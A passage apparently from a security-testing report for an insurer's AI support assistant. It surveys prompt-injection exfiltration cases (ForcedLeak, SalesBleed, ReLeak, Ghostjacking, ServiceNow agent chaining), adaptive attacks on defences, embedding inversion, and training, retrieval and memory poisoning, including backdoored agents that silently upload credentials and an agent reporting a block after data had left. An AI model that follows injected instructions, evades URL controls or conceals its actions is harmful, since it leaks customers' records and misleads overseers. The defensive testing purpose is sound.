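The attack text went into the form's Description field. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, reports that the field holds about 42,000 characters, far more than a sales enquiry needs and enough for a list of instructions. When an employee asked the agent to process the lead, it did so and also followed the hidden instructions. It collected the email addresses of other leads and put them in an image's URL, so loading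 the image sent them to an outside server.

Salesforce's content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load material, should have blocked an image from an unknown server. But one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for $5. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison called the flaw a classic case of the "lethal trifecta", his name for an agent that combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out.

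In the demonstration, the researchers took email addresses. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* gives a longer list of what an attacker might have taken, including customers' contact details, internal communications, historical records and the sales pipeline. The researchers did not take everything on that list.

Salesforce bought back the domain and by 8 September 2025 had begun enforcing Trusted URLs, a control that stops agents from sending output to addresses outside an approved list. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce said the control protects data "after a successful prompt injection". The company was fixing the fourth step and expected the second to still fail sometimes. Users were also advised to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions, since a malicious entry made before the fix would still be in the database.

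A Salesforce spokesperson told SecurityWeek that prompt injection "remains a complex and evolving area" and that the company was investing in controls and working with researchers (*Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*). The published statement does not address whether anyone had used ForcedLeak against a customer.

### SalesBleed

The repair relied heavily on one list of approved addresses, and within a year researchers found a way past it. Other flaws turned up in the meantime. According to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), Capsule Security found in April 2026 that attackers could use public forms to extract company data through Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both Salesforce and Microsoft issued patches.

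On 24 September 2026 the security company Zenity published SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses it had reported to Salesforce on 1 June. The attack used the same entry point as ForcedLeak, a Web-to-Lead form. An outsider could hide instructions in the form without logging in to the target's Salesforce system, and the instructions took effect when an agent later processed the record (Poireault, 2026, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*). In Zenity's test environment, the agent could read the customer accounts table as well as the leads table, according to a Japanese report on the research (三村, 2026, *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*).

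The Russian report *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the Trusted URLs check mishandled certain domain endings and special character sequences. This time the attackers didn't need a forgotten domain, because a suitably written address could pass the check even though Salesforce didn't trust its owner. The agent put customer data into the address of an image, and the employee's browser tried to load the image.

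Poireault describes the channel as DNS-based. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory, which a browser uses to find a website's numerical address before contacting it. The lookup eventually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. If the attacker owns the domain and the agent has written a customer's details into the first part of the site's name, the lookup alone sends the attacker those details, whether or not the image exists or ever appears. A control that acts only when the browser requests the image is therefore too late to prevent the leak.

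Antipov reports that Agentforce could tell the employee that security policy had blocked the content when the request containing the data had already gone out. A tester who relied on that message would have wrongly recorded a successful defence. The testers' own server would have received the request, which is a good reason to put a detector at the receiving end of every channel that could carry data out.

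Zenity found a second way to extract data, through the workplace messaging service Slack. When someone posts a link, Slack fetches the page behind it to show a preview, so data in the link's address leaves as soon as the message appears, even if nobody clicks. A third weakness let an outsider use Agentforce to post phishing messages in Slack that appeared to come from a trusted colleague, because the agent could reply in conversations without asking for approval or clearly showing who had prompted the message.

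In the demonstrations, Zenity took company names, deal sizes and email addresses. In a report quoted by Poireault, Zenity adds that the hidden text "could have asked for anything" the agent's query tool could reach, and that this usually includes accounts and contacts. The hostile lead stayed in the database, so each new request about it could trigger the instructions.

Salesforce repaired the weaknesses in stages. Poireault says it repaired the URL check on 18 August, while 三村 and Antipov report that the researchers confirmed the repair on 19 August. On 20 August Zenity confirmed that Slack messages now showed who was behind them, and by 21 September it had confirmed the remaining repairs, including a rule that an employee must approve risky Slack actions. That rule needs its own test, and the AI Exchange suggests trying to rush or confuse the person who approves, or sending so many requests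 that they stop reading them.

No one assigned SalesBleed a CVE number, the identifier companies use to track known vulnerabilities, so a Salesforce customer that relies on CVE lists to learn about flaws would have missed it. 三村 found no confirmed exploitation in the public material.

A regression test based on ForcedLeak wouldn't have found SalesBleed either. The old attack sent data to a domain that Salesforce now controlled, so it would have failed every time. To find the new flaw, a tester had to work out what the repair relied on and attack that. The insurer's tests of the approved list should therefore include malformed addresses, unusual domain endings and lookups that never lead to a page. Someone should also check periodically that the insurer or a current supplier still owns every domain on the list.

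### From EchoLeak to ReLeak

Other companies had this problem before Salesforce. Zenity traces data exfiltration through image addresses to June 2023, when researcher Johann Rehberger used one to take data from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. On 11 June 2025, Aim Labs published EchoLeak, an attack in which a crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's mail and documents, leak data without the user clicking anything. Itay Ravia, head of Aim Labs, later described ForcedLeak as a variant of EchoLeak.

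The same team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot on 3 December 2026. Simonovich (2026) presents them in *ReLeak* as a sequel to EchoLeak. The attacks again start with an email, which the victim doesn't have to open. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that when Copilot came across the email during a normal request, it could follow the instructions inside and collect anything the employee was allowed to read.

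The three attacks differ in how the data gets out. One uses an image address, which Microsoft's search engine, Bing, passes to the attacker by fetching it. Another gets Copilot to create a document containing a link, which Microsoft's background software visits while processing the file. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that this can happen after the chat has ended, so a tester who stops watching when the answer appears would miss it. The third gets Copilot to run a program that contacts the attacker's server directly, from an isolated environment that Microsoft's documentation described as cut off from outside networks.

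Microsoft received the reports between 29 July and 20 August and patched the flaws between 17 September and 15 November. Each route worked independently, so fixing one would have left the other two open. Microsoft also had a filter meant to catch injected instructions. According to Punto Informatico, Copilot accepted instructions that looked like legitimate requests, although it did not carry out direct commands. The insurer's testers should therefore focus more on tickets that read like routine office procedure than on tickets that order the assistant to ignore its rules.

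### Defences against attackers who adapt

The Cato researchers found ReLeak by having AI agents write malicious prompts, test them on Copilot and try again. This is an adaptive attack, which the attacker redesigns after studying the defence, and it is much harder to withstand than a fixed list of prompts.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The researchers built attacks for each defence and kept improving them until most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

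The 12 defences work in four broad ways:

- Some change the prompt. They mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, or repeat the user's request after it.
- Others train the model to ignore instructions in the wrong place.
- Filters use a separate model to look for suspicious text. The adaptive attacks beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.
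- The last group relies on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. One such defence, MELON, runs the model a second time without the user's request. If the model still asks for the same tools, the untrusted text must have prompted it. Attacks that took no account of this check succeeded 76% of the time, and attacks designed around it succeeded 95% of the time.

The automated attacks shared a simple loop. A program proposed attack texts, scored how close each came to success and used the best to produce the next batch. Depending on the defence, the proposals came from another language model, from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or from calculations on the target model's weights. The researchers also ran a public competition with a $20,000 prize fund. More than 500 people took part, and together they beat every defence they faced.

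These rates are probably higher than a fraudster with a ticket form would achieve. The researchers could try repeatedly and see each result, whereas someone who plants a ticket at the insurer learns nothing until a record arrives, and hundreds of odd tickets might attract attention. This difference matters less for products on general sale, because a criminal can subscribe to the same assistant, practise on their own account and send the victim only the version that works. The paper also tested defences that try to keep the model from obeying injected instructions. Its results give no reason to doubt an email tool that can't send to strangers, because injected instructions can't change the tool's code.

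If a supplier claims that its filter stops 99% of injections, the insurer should ask who wrote the test attacks and whether the writers knew about the filter. A filter that scores well on last year's public collection of attacks may still miss new ones.

Attack success rates from 2026 are no more reassuring, though the evidence is thinner. In August 2026 Tenet Security presented "Ghostjacking", an attack on AI agents that help programmers and security staff. In one version, an attacker sends a website a request that its firewall will block, and the firewall copies the request into its log word for word. When an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent treats the attacker's text as a genuine finding. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that this worked in nine of ten attempts on Anthropic's Claude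 Code, in a set-up that the firewall's maker, Cloudflare, recommended.

Nine successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The test also covered only one combination of agent, permissions and firewall, and it targeted a company's web settings, not its customer records. Tenet's claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable needs even more caution. The figures reported with it, 42% for Cloudflare and 48% for the monitoring service Datadog, count companies that use the products, and a company can use either without connecting an agent to it. Still, the attack suggests adding error logs to the insurer's list of entry points, because if staff ask an agent to summarise them, anyone who can cause an error can write to that agent.

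### Demonstrations and crimes

Researchers carried out all the attacks described so far, but news coverage doesn't always make that clear. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", although the hackers were Cato's researchers and Cato knew of no affected customers. The introduction to SecurityWeek's article on ForcedLeak refers to an attack that stole Salesforce data, but the article describes a demonstration. The AI-written OECD entry on Capsule's findings calls the flaws "exploited in practice" but identifies no criminal case. Counts of criminal incidents that rely on headlines or automated databases will therefore include some research.

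Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use indirect injection against AI agents. However, none of these reports, up to December 2026, names a company whose customer data criminals stole through prompt injection.

The lack of reported thefts is reassuring only to the extent that companies would notice them. A thief who guesses passwords leaves a record of failed logins. In SalesBleed, an authorized employee asked the agent to process a lead, the agent read records it had permission to read, and a browser looked up an image. Each event would look normal in its own log. A company that lost data this way might never find out, and one that did might not publish the cause. Reports may also be lacking because criminals still have easier ways in.

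The insurer can at least look for attempts by searching old tickets for hidden text, outside addresses and sentences directed at an AI system, since hostile text has to be stored somewhere before an assistant reads it. To find out whether an attempt succeeded, the insurer would also need records of what retrieval added to each conversation, the model's tool calls and which outside addresses the system contacted. Many companies don't keep all three, and the insurer would have to start keeping them before the theft it wanted to investigate.

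## Testing who can reach which records through search and tools

The insurer would learn of a theft from logs like these only after it had happened. To estimate the damage in advance, testers can assume that the model follows every instruction from an attacker, then work out which customer records it could reach. This assumption is pessimistic, but it removes the least predictable part of the system from the calculation. Testers then have only ordinary software to check, which consists of a search index, a few tools and the permission checks on each. A permission check should return the same result every time, so one attempt per case is usually enough, whereas measuring the burst-pipe attack took 200 conversations.

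### Whose permissions the assistant uses

Which records a user can reach depends mostly on the account that the assistant uses to log in to the database. Developers may give the assistant a single account of its own, called a service account, because that is quick to set up. If this account can read every policy, the assistant can too, whoever is using it and even if the model follows its instructions exactly.

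The alternative is to pass on the identity of the person asking. When a customer logs in, the website issues a token, a signed string that proves who she is. The assistant's software attaches the token to every search and tool call, and the database returns only what she could see in the customer portal. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes a similar step for company ChatGPT accounts. After an administrator adds a custom app, each user must link their own account before using it.

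Suppose one of the insurer's claims handlers has 150 cases. The two designs then compare like this:

| Who starts the conversation | Records in reach, shared account | Records in reach, asker's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| A customer | 200,000 | 1 |
| The claims handler | 200,000 | 150 |
| A database administrator | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The administrator's row matters because if an administrator asks the assistant to summarise a ticket written by an attacker, the attacker gains a route to every record. Testers should therefore work out which records the assistant can reach for the most privileged person likely to use it, as well as for a customer. They should also look for jobs that run when nobody is logged in. A program that sorts new tickets overnight has no logged-in customer whose permissions it can use, so it may run under a service account even if the chat window doesn't.

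Design documents can be out of date about which account requests records from the database. It is more reliable to log in as an invented customer, ask about a claim and check the database log to see which account made the request.

### Querying the index without the model

Permissions are easy to lose in retrieval because the search software works from a copy of the data. It splits each ticket into passages, computes an embedding for each and stores the results in an index. The rule about who may read the ticket stays in the ticket system unless a developer attaches it to every passage and makes every search apply it.

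The OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to query the index directly with the credentials of different users and tenants, and to compare the results with the source system's permissions. The insurer's team could create 20 invented customers with five tickets each, then have a script log in as each customer and search for each of the 100 tickets, for a total of 2,000 searches. Customers should find their own tickets, which accounts for 100 searches. The other 1,900 are for another customer's ticket, and the results should include nothing from that ticket.

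The wording of the searches affects the result. An index returns only the closest matches, so a search for "burst pipe" might leave out a stranger's ticket because ten others matched better, and the testers would wrongly credit the permission check. Searching for a ticket's own words should bring it to the top if the index returns it at all. The 100 permitted searches are also needed because an index that returned nothing to anyone would pass the other 1,900.

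If a search returns another customer's ticket, the test has failed, even if the model doesn't use it, because the data has already crossed the trust boundary, according to the AI Exchange. By the time the model replies, the insurer may have sent the ticket to the company that hosts the model and copied it into its own logs. Only the model's behaviour then prevents the customer in the conversation from seeing the ticket, and that behaviour varies. If 5,000 conversations a week brought up another customer's ticket and the model withheld it in 99.9% of them, five customers a week would still read something about someone else.

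Permissions also change over time. The AI Exchange recommends checking that when someone deletes, corrects or restricts a document, the change reaches the index and any cache (a store of recent results that saves repeating a search). For example, a couple with a joint home policy might separate, and the insurer might then remove the husband from the policy. If the index still has the old permissions, he can ask the assistant about recent claims and learn his wife's new address. Testers can test for this with two invented customers. They confirm that both can find a ticket, remove one from the policy, and repeat that customer's search every few minutes until the ticket no longer appears. The report should state how long this takes, since an hour's delay may be tolerable for a corrected spelling but dangerous for a new address.

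Where several companies share a support desk, the same tests apply between tenants. The AI Exchange suggests trying to reach another tenant's content through both direct queries and planted text. Caches need a separate test. The tester searches for a phrase as an employee of one invented company, then immediately searches for the same phrase as an employee of another. If the software stores cached results by search words alone, the second search will return the first company's tickets. A script that finishes testing one company before starting on the next might miss this, because the cached results could expire in between.

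### Reconstructing text from embeddings

An intruder who steals a copy of the index, perhaps from a backup, bypasses all these checks. Some companies store embeddings without the original text and assume nobody can read them. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, for instance, turns a sentence into 1,536 numbers that look meaningless to a person.

Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, challenged that assumption with a method called vec2text. One trained model makes a first guess at the text from its embedding. The attacker computes the embedding of the guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess. The attacker repeats this until the guess stops getting closer. In the strongest setting, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

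Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted the method to newer commercial models. They tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories and allowed up to five rounds of correction. The attack recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, counting only exact matches apart from capitals and stray spaces. The rates for Mistral's embedding model were 31.6% and 18.5%. The experiment assumes that the attacker has the embeddings, knows which model produced them and can send that model their own text, which anyone can do by buying access to a commercial model. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five professional graphics cards, which a fraud gang could rent.

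The health-related texts were requests that people might type to a chatbot, and many may have followed stock patterns, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease. This could have made them easier to reconstruct, so the 47.4% is a poor guide to results on medical records. Elaasar and Lopes also trained each attack only once and did not separately measure how often it recovered names or numbers, which matter most in a customer's file. An inexact reconstruction could still do harm, for example if it gets the house number wrong but reveals the diagnosis.

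Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the main results of the 2023 work and found that the method is sensitive to the length of the text. The insurer's tickets are mostly longer than 80 characters, which probably helps protect them. But the method recovered some password-like strings, which have no ordinary meaning to guide the guesses. Adding random noise to the embeddings, or storing the numbers less precisely, made reconstruction harder. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), all the reconstruction attacks it compares need either access to the embedding model or leaked texts paired with their embeddings. One of the newest, Zero2Text, needs no training in advance, so attackers may soon be able to skip the two and a half days of training.

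The AI Exchange recommends giving testers read access to the index, as if they had stolen a password or a backup, and having them try to reconstruct the text from the embeddings. Testers should first check whether the index also stores the text itself. It may well do so, because the model needs the text to answer a customer, and a thief could then read it without reconstructing anything.

### A changed customer number

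Tools need the same kind of direct test. Suppose an invented customer with the number 1041 logs in and asks about her claim. The testers capture the model's request to the lookup tool and send altered copies straight to the access controls under her login:

| Request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Number 1041 | Her record |
| Number 1042, another invented customer | Refusal |
| Both numbers at once | Refusal |
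| No number | Refusal, and no list of customers |
| Number 1041 with an expired login | Refusal |
| A new email address for 1041 | No change until she confirms it outside the chat |

The last request tests whether an attacker can get round a restriction on the email tool. Even if the tool sends only to the address on the customer's file, an attacker who can change that address can receive her record.

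Suppose the developers wrote no permission check and only added a sentence to the model's fixed instructions telling it to look up only the customer who is logged in. A tester asks for customer 1042 in the chat window 100 times, and the model refuses every time. The tester then sends the same request directly to the lookup tool and receives the file. The 100 refusals came from the model, and they are weak evidence even of how reliably it refuses, because a model that complies once in every 50 attempts on average will still refuse 100 in a row about 13% of the time.

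An access control checks a request against facts that the requester can't alter, such as the customer number tied to her login. The sentence in the fixed instructions is only more text in the model's context, and the AI Exchange warns that nothing enforces such an instruction against prompt injection. The insurer could have its software take the customer number from the login, so the model can't change it.

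Changing an identifier is an old web-testing technique that still works on some AI products. Walker (2026) reports in *CVE-2026-30950 Allows Chat Session Hijacking In AutoGPT* that any logged-in user of AutoGPT, a platform for building agents, could take over another person's chat by supplying its session ID. The attacker could then read the whole conversation, and its owner lost access. The attack required knowing the ID but did not require tricking the model. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

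### Agents that pass tasks to one another

An attack can also succeed when every permission check works as intended. In AppOmni's own account of his ServiceNow test, Aaron Costello created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. As that user, he filed a ticket with hidden instructions to fetch the contents of another ticket that the user couldn't open. An administrator then asked an AI agent to categorise the new ticket. The agent could not fetch the other ticket itself, so it called a second agent that could read and edit records. The second agent copied the forbidden text into Costello's ticket, where he could read it without anyone sending an email.

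ServiceNow's agents normally run with the permissions of the person who started the conversation, which is the same design that protects the insurer's customers from one another. In this test, that person was an administrator entitled to read both tickets, so the permission checks allowed the request. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give the attacker's account an administrator's role.

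Three default settings made this possible. The standard language models supported agents finding one another, the software grouped agents deployed in the same place into one team, and it made each new agent available to the rest. Costello largely accepts ServiceNow's view that the system was working as designed, though he finds that alarming. The Hacker News quotes him calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

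ServiceNow's reply is defensible as a description of its software, because it sells agents that cooperate and companies can change the settings. The reply is less reassuring to a company whose customers' tickets reach the wrong people. AdExchanger contrasts the case with BodySnatcher, another flaw that AppOmni found in ServiceNow, which let an attacker impersonate an account holder by knowing only their email address. ServiceNow fixed BodySnatcher quickly. If the insurer's testers used the supplier's documentation as their standard, they would report BodySnatcher but pass the cooperating agents, so they should compare the results with the insurer's own rules about who may read which records.

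If the support assistant can send requests to the insurer's second agent, which would settle small claims, testers should therefore count that agent's tools as the assistant's own, even though nobody has changed the assistant's permissions. AppOmni recommends dividing agents into teams by task and having a person approve any action that edits records or sends email. Testers should try such an action to check that the approval request appears, because one ServiceNow setting, off by default, can make an agent run all its tools without approval.

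### A hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts

Two tenants can also exchange data through a service that people don't expect to hold any. Check Point Research reported on 8 September 2026 that Alexey Bukhteyev had found such a channel between ChatGPT accounts.

ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments that should have no contact with other accounts' containers. Willison (2026), in *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, had found in January that code in them couldn't reach the internet in general but could fetch software packages through internal servers. Check Point found that containers from different accounts could reach the same package server. According to IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, the credentials in each container let it read and write labels on stored files, so one account could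 write a label and another could read it moments later. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* adds that the researchers split longer data into pieces and reassembled them at the other end.

An attacker had to get an instruction into the victim's session before using the channel for theft. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to do this: a prompt that the victim pasted in, a shared conversation, or a customised version of ChatGPT. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and also collected a command from the package server. In the demonstration, it read email from the victim's connected Gmail account and left the results on the server for the attacker. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) mentions only one visible sign, a small "Talked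 to Gmail" label that appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail.

The attacker could get only what the victim's session already had permission to read, and couldn't pick a stranger's account and open its mailbox. OpenAI has confirmed that it retired the package server, which closed this route.

A tester who had checked only whether one container could contact another would have found the separation intact. For a shared support desk, the testers should list every service that both tenants' software can reach, including caches, message queues and package servers. They should then write a canary from one tenant's account and look for it from the other's, which takes minutes and doesn't involve a model.

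### A retailer's shopping assistant

In March 2026, Rein Security tested a major retailer's shopping assistant on its own initiative and combined several such weaknesses in one attack. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes the stages. The researchers brought in their own instructions through the assistant's product comparison feature, which could fetch pages from outside websites. They then bypassed the check that kept conversations to shopping by using the shop's ordinary search field, which filtered requests less strictly than the chat window. They got the assistant to reveal internal instructions and details of its tools, and used these to write an input that, they say, made the retailer's server run their code. They also found keys for Google Maps in the mobile app's traffic.

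Following instructions in a fetched page is a flaw in the model. The uneven filtering and the exposed keys are ordinary mistakes that a conventional tester might have found, although a report on either alone could have rated it as minor. The filter is easy to check at the insurer. The testers take a request that the chat window blocks and submit it through every other field whose text reaches the assistant, including the ticket form and the portal's search box.

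Code execution would be the most serious stage for customer data, because an intruder who can run code on the assistant's server can bypass the lookup tool and its checks. The exposure then depends on which passwords and keys the server holds. SRLabs, a security consultancy, notes that AI applications collect powerful credentials for legitimate reasons, and that one leak of a server's settings can expose systems well beyond the application. If the insurer's lookup tool checks every login but the database password is stored on the same server as the assistant, the intruder can still reach all 200,000 records.

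Rein accessed no data beyond its own test session, so the case doesn't show how many shoppers' records an attacker could have taken. Rein reported the flaws to the retailer on 13 March and said they were still unfixed when it published on 16 July. It withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, which makes the claims hard for outsiders to check.

All three reports come from security vendors, which gain customers when such findings cause alarm. AppOmni's article promotes its own product for monitoring agents, and Rein uses its case to argue that filtering what enters and leaves a model isn't enough. ServiceNow and OpenAI each confirmed part of what the researchers found, but no confirmation from the retailer has appeared, so the claim that Rein's code ran on the retailer's server needs the most caution.

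## Testing for data poisoning

Even if every permission check works, the insurer's assistant can mislead customers if someone has tampered with the material it learned from or searches. An attacker has three possible targets:

| Target | Who can write to it | When the effect appears | How long it lasts | Risk to customer data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | For the general-purpose model, anyone who can post on the public web; for fine-tuning, customers, staff and any contractor who prepares the conversations | After the next training run, and perhaps only when a trigger appears | Until further training removes it or the insurer replaces the model | A backdoor that sends records out or gives false answers |
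| Ticket store | Anyone who can file a ticket | As soon as a search returns the planted ticket | Until someone deletes the ticket and every copy of it | False answers, which staff may then enter in a customer's file |
| Agent memory | The user, and anyone whose text the agent reads | In a later session | Until someone deletes the note | False facts about a customer, or a standing instruction to share her data |

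Because a poisoned ticket may contain no instructions, a filter built to catch prompt injection can miss it.

Poisoned training data can also expose records directly. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes an earlier attack, Back-Reveal, which fine-tunes an agent to react to certain triggers. When a trigger appears, the agent uses its memory tools to retrieve what it has stored about the user, then sends it out in requests that look like ordinary searches.

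### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) challenged researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and 0.1% of it soon becomes an impractical amount to write. The study, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, mainly examined pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text collected largely from the web.

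The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes normally until the trigger phrase appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

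The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which matters more to the insurer because it fine-tunes its own model. When they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

The backdoor's gibberish output is a nuisance, but it doesn't disclose anyone's claim. The pretraining experiments also didn't include the training that turns a model into an assistant, so they don't show whether the backdoor would survive it. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German weakened as the model continued to train on clean text. Anthropic's summary leaves open whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

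A follow-up that shares two researchers with the first study suggests that some harmful actions need far more poisoned text. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to create an agent that would download and run an attacker's program. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five training runs. When they poisoned 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command in 50.9% of attempts. With 32 attempts at each test prompt, it issued the command at least once for 92.7% of prompts. The trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. A rare string of symbols used as the trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Both backdoors survived three further stages of clean training.

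It is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters more for this behaviour. In one model, 50,000 poisoned documents produced a backdoor that worked on 20.8% of prompts. In a larger model trained on two and a half times as much text, the same number produced a backdoor that worked on 0.8%. These were single runs, so the difference may be chance.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the number of poisoned examples matters more in fine-tuning than their share of the data. They trained agents to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026, while still doing the job the user had asked for. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples but often did with about 1,000 or more, whatever their share of the data. Once in place, it worked on at least 99.6%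 of triggered requests, and the agent's replies didn't mention the upload.

However, the insurer can't treat 750 as a safe limit. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an attack success rate above 90% from poisoning about 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Further training on clean examples of preferred answers deactivated that backdoor, but Hu and colleagues found that the same training method left theirs almost unchanged. The insurer therefore has to test whether a backdoor persists in its own model and training process.

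### Who can get text into the training data

An attacker also has to get the documents past the software that collects and filters web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds for someone who posts comments on other people's websites. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the sampled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying these three rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of success.

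At that rate, getting 250 documents into a training set would take about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting. Getting in 500,000 documents would take nearly 400 million attempts. The insurer's more immediate concern is its own fine-tuning data, which is much smaller and comes from people it can identify.

Customers write only their own side of each old support conversation. If the insurer trains its model to imitate only the staff's replies, as Pallakonda and colleagues did with their assistant's replies, a customer can supply a trigger but can't directly write the harmful response. A contractor who cleans up the transcripts can write both the trigger and the response. Testers should therefore try poisoning the data once with a customer's access and once with a contractor's.

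### From PoisonedRAG to a single planted text

The ticket store is easier to poison because planted text can take effect without a training run. According to *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), the attack succeeds only if the search returns the planted text and that text then leads the model to give the attacker's answer.

They met the conditions by joining two pieces of text. The first was the question the attacker expected someone to ask, because the closest match to a question is a copy of it. The second was a short passage, written by another language model, that supported the false answer. At the insurer, a planted ticket could open with a question about receipts for plumbing repairs and continue with a plausible account of a claim that staff paid without a receipt.

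With five such texts per question in a store of about 2.7 million passages, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 questions. When the texts contained only the question, the search returned them every time, but the attack succeeded only 3% of the time. When they contained only the false passage, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, because the search often missed them.

The 97% figure was measured under conditions that favoured the attacker. The system gave the model five passages per question, and the researchers had planted five for each, so true passages rarely reached the model. The researchers also knew the exact wording of each question. The models tested, including PaLM 2 and GPT-4, are now old.

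Later attacks need less text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents an attack that uses one planted text per question. In *Confundo* (2026), one text of about 32 words was enough for a high success rate, and the attack reached 88% on two models. But in a test reported in *TRIS* (2026), one planted document never succeeded, two succeeded 47% of the time and five 66%. A filter on the search results cut the five-document rate to 8%. The insurer can't assume that any of these success rates applies to its own system, because the rate depends on the attack, the model and how many passages the search returns.

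Counting only the attacker's preferred answer can also miss much of the damage. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment that planted five passages for each question about building regulations. The search returned nearly all of them. The attacker's figure replaced the true one in only 22% to 27% of answers, but the true figure was missing from 60% to 62%. A customer who asks about her claim deadline may miss it if she gets no usable answer, just as she may if she gets the wrong date.

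Several planted documents are easier to detect than one. *GuardRAG* (2026) found that, in 896 of 900 test queries, poisoned documents were closer in meaning to one another than to the genuine ones. A defender can look for such clusters. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that looks for an answer recurring across several documents. The detector performed worse as the number of planted documents fell, and the paper leaves detecting a single one to future work.

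### False memories

If the insurer switches on its assistant's memory, an attacker can poison the notes it keeps about a particular customer. For example, a customer might upload a builder's quote for her repairs containing text that gets the assistant to record that she wants claim payments sent to the builder's account. She may see nothing odd in that conversation, but the next time she asks about payment, the assistant could treat the note as her own request.

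*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of delayed attack in three steps: whether the assistant stores the false memory, whether it later retrieves that memory, and whether the memory then changes the conversation. GPT-5.5 stored the poisoned memories up to 99.8% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. Those figures measure only the first step, not how often the whole attack succeeds.

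Some earlier memory attacks were less practical. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), one needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which software that removes duplicates would prevent. Newer attacks can be harder to screen out. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that defences that check memories before storing them are much less effective against attacks that go beyond a directly false entry, for example by staying dormant until a particular context arises.

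*MemoryDojo* (2026) describes an agent that writes to memory when a session ends and reads from it before the next one starts. Testers of such a system have to close the session and open a new one, or they will only be testing the context. They should also check whether a note from one customer's session can appear in another's.

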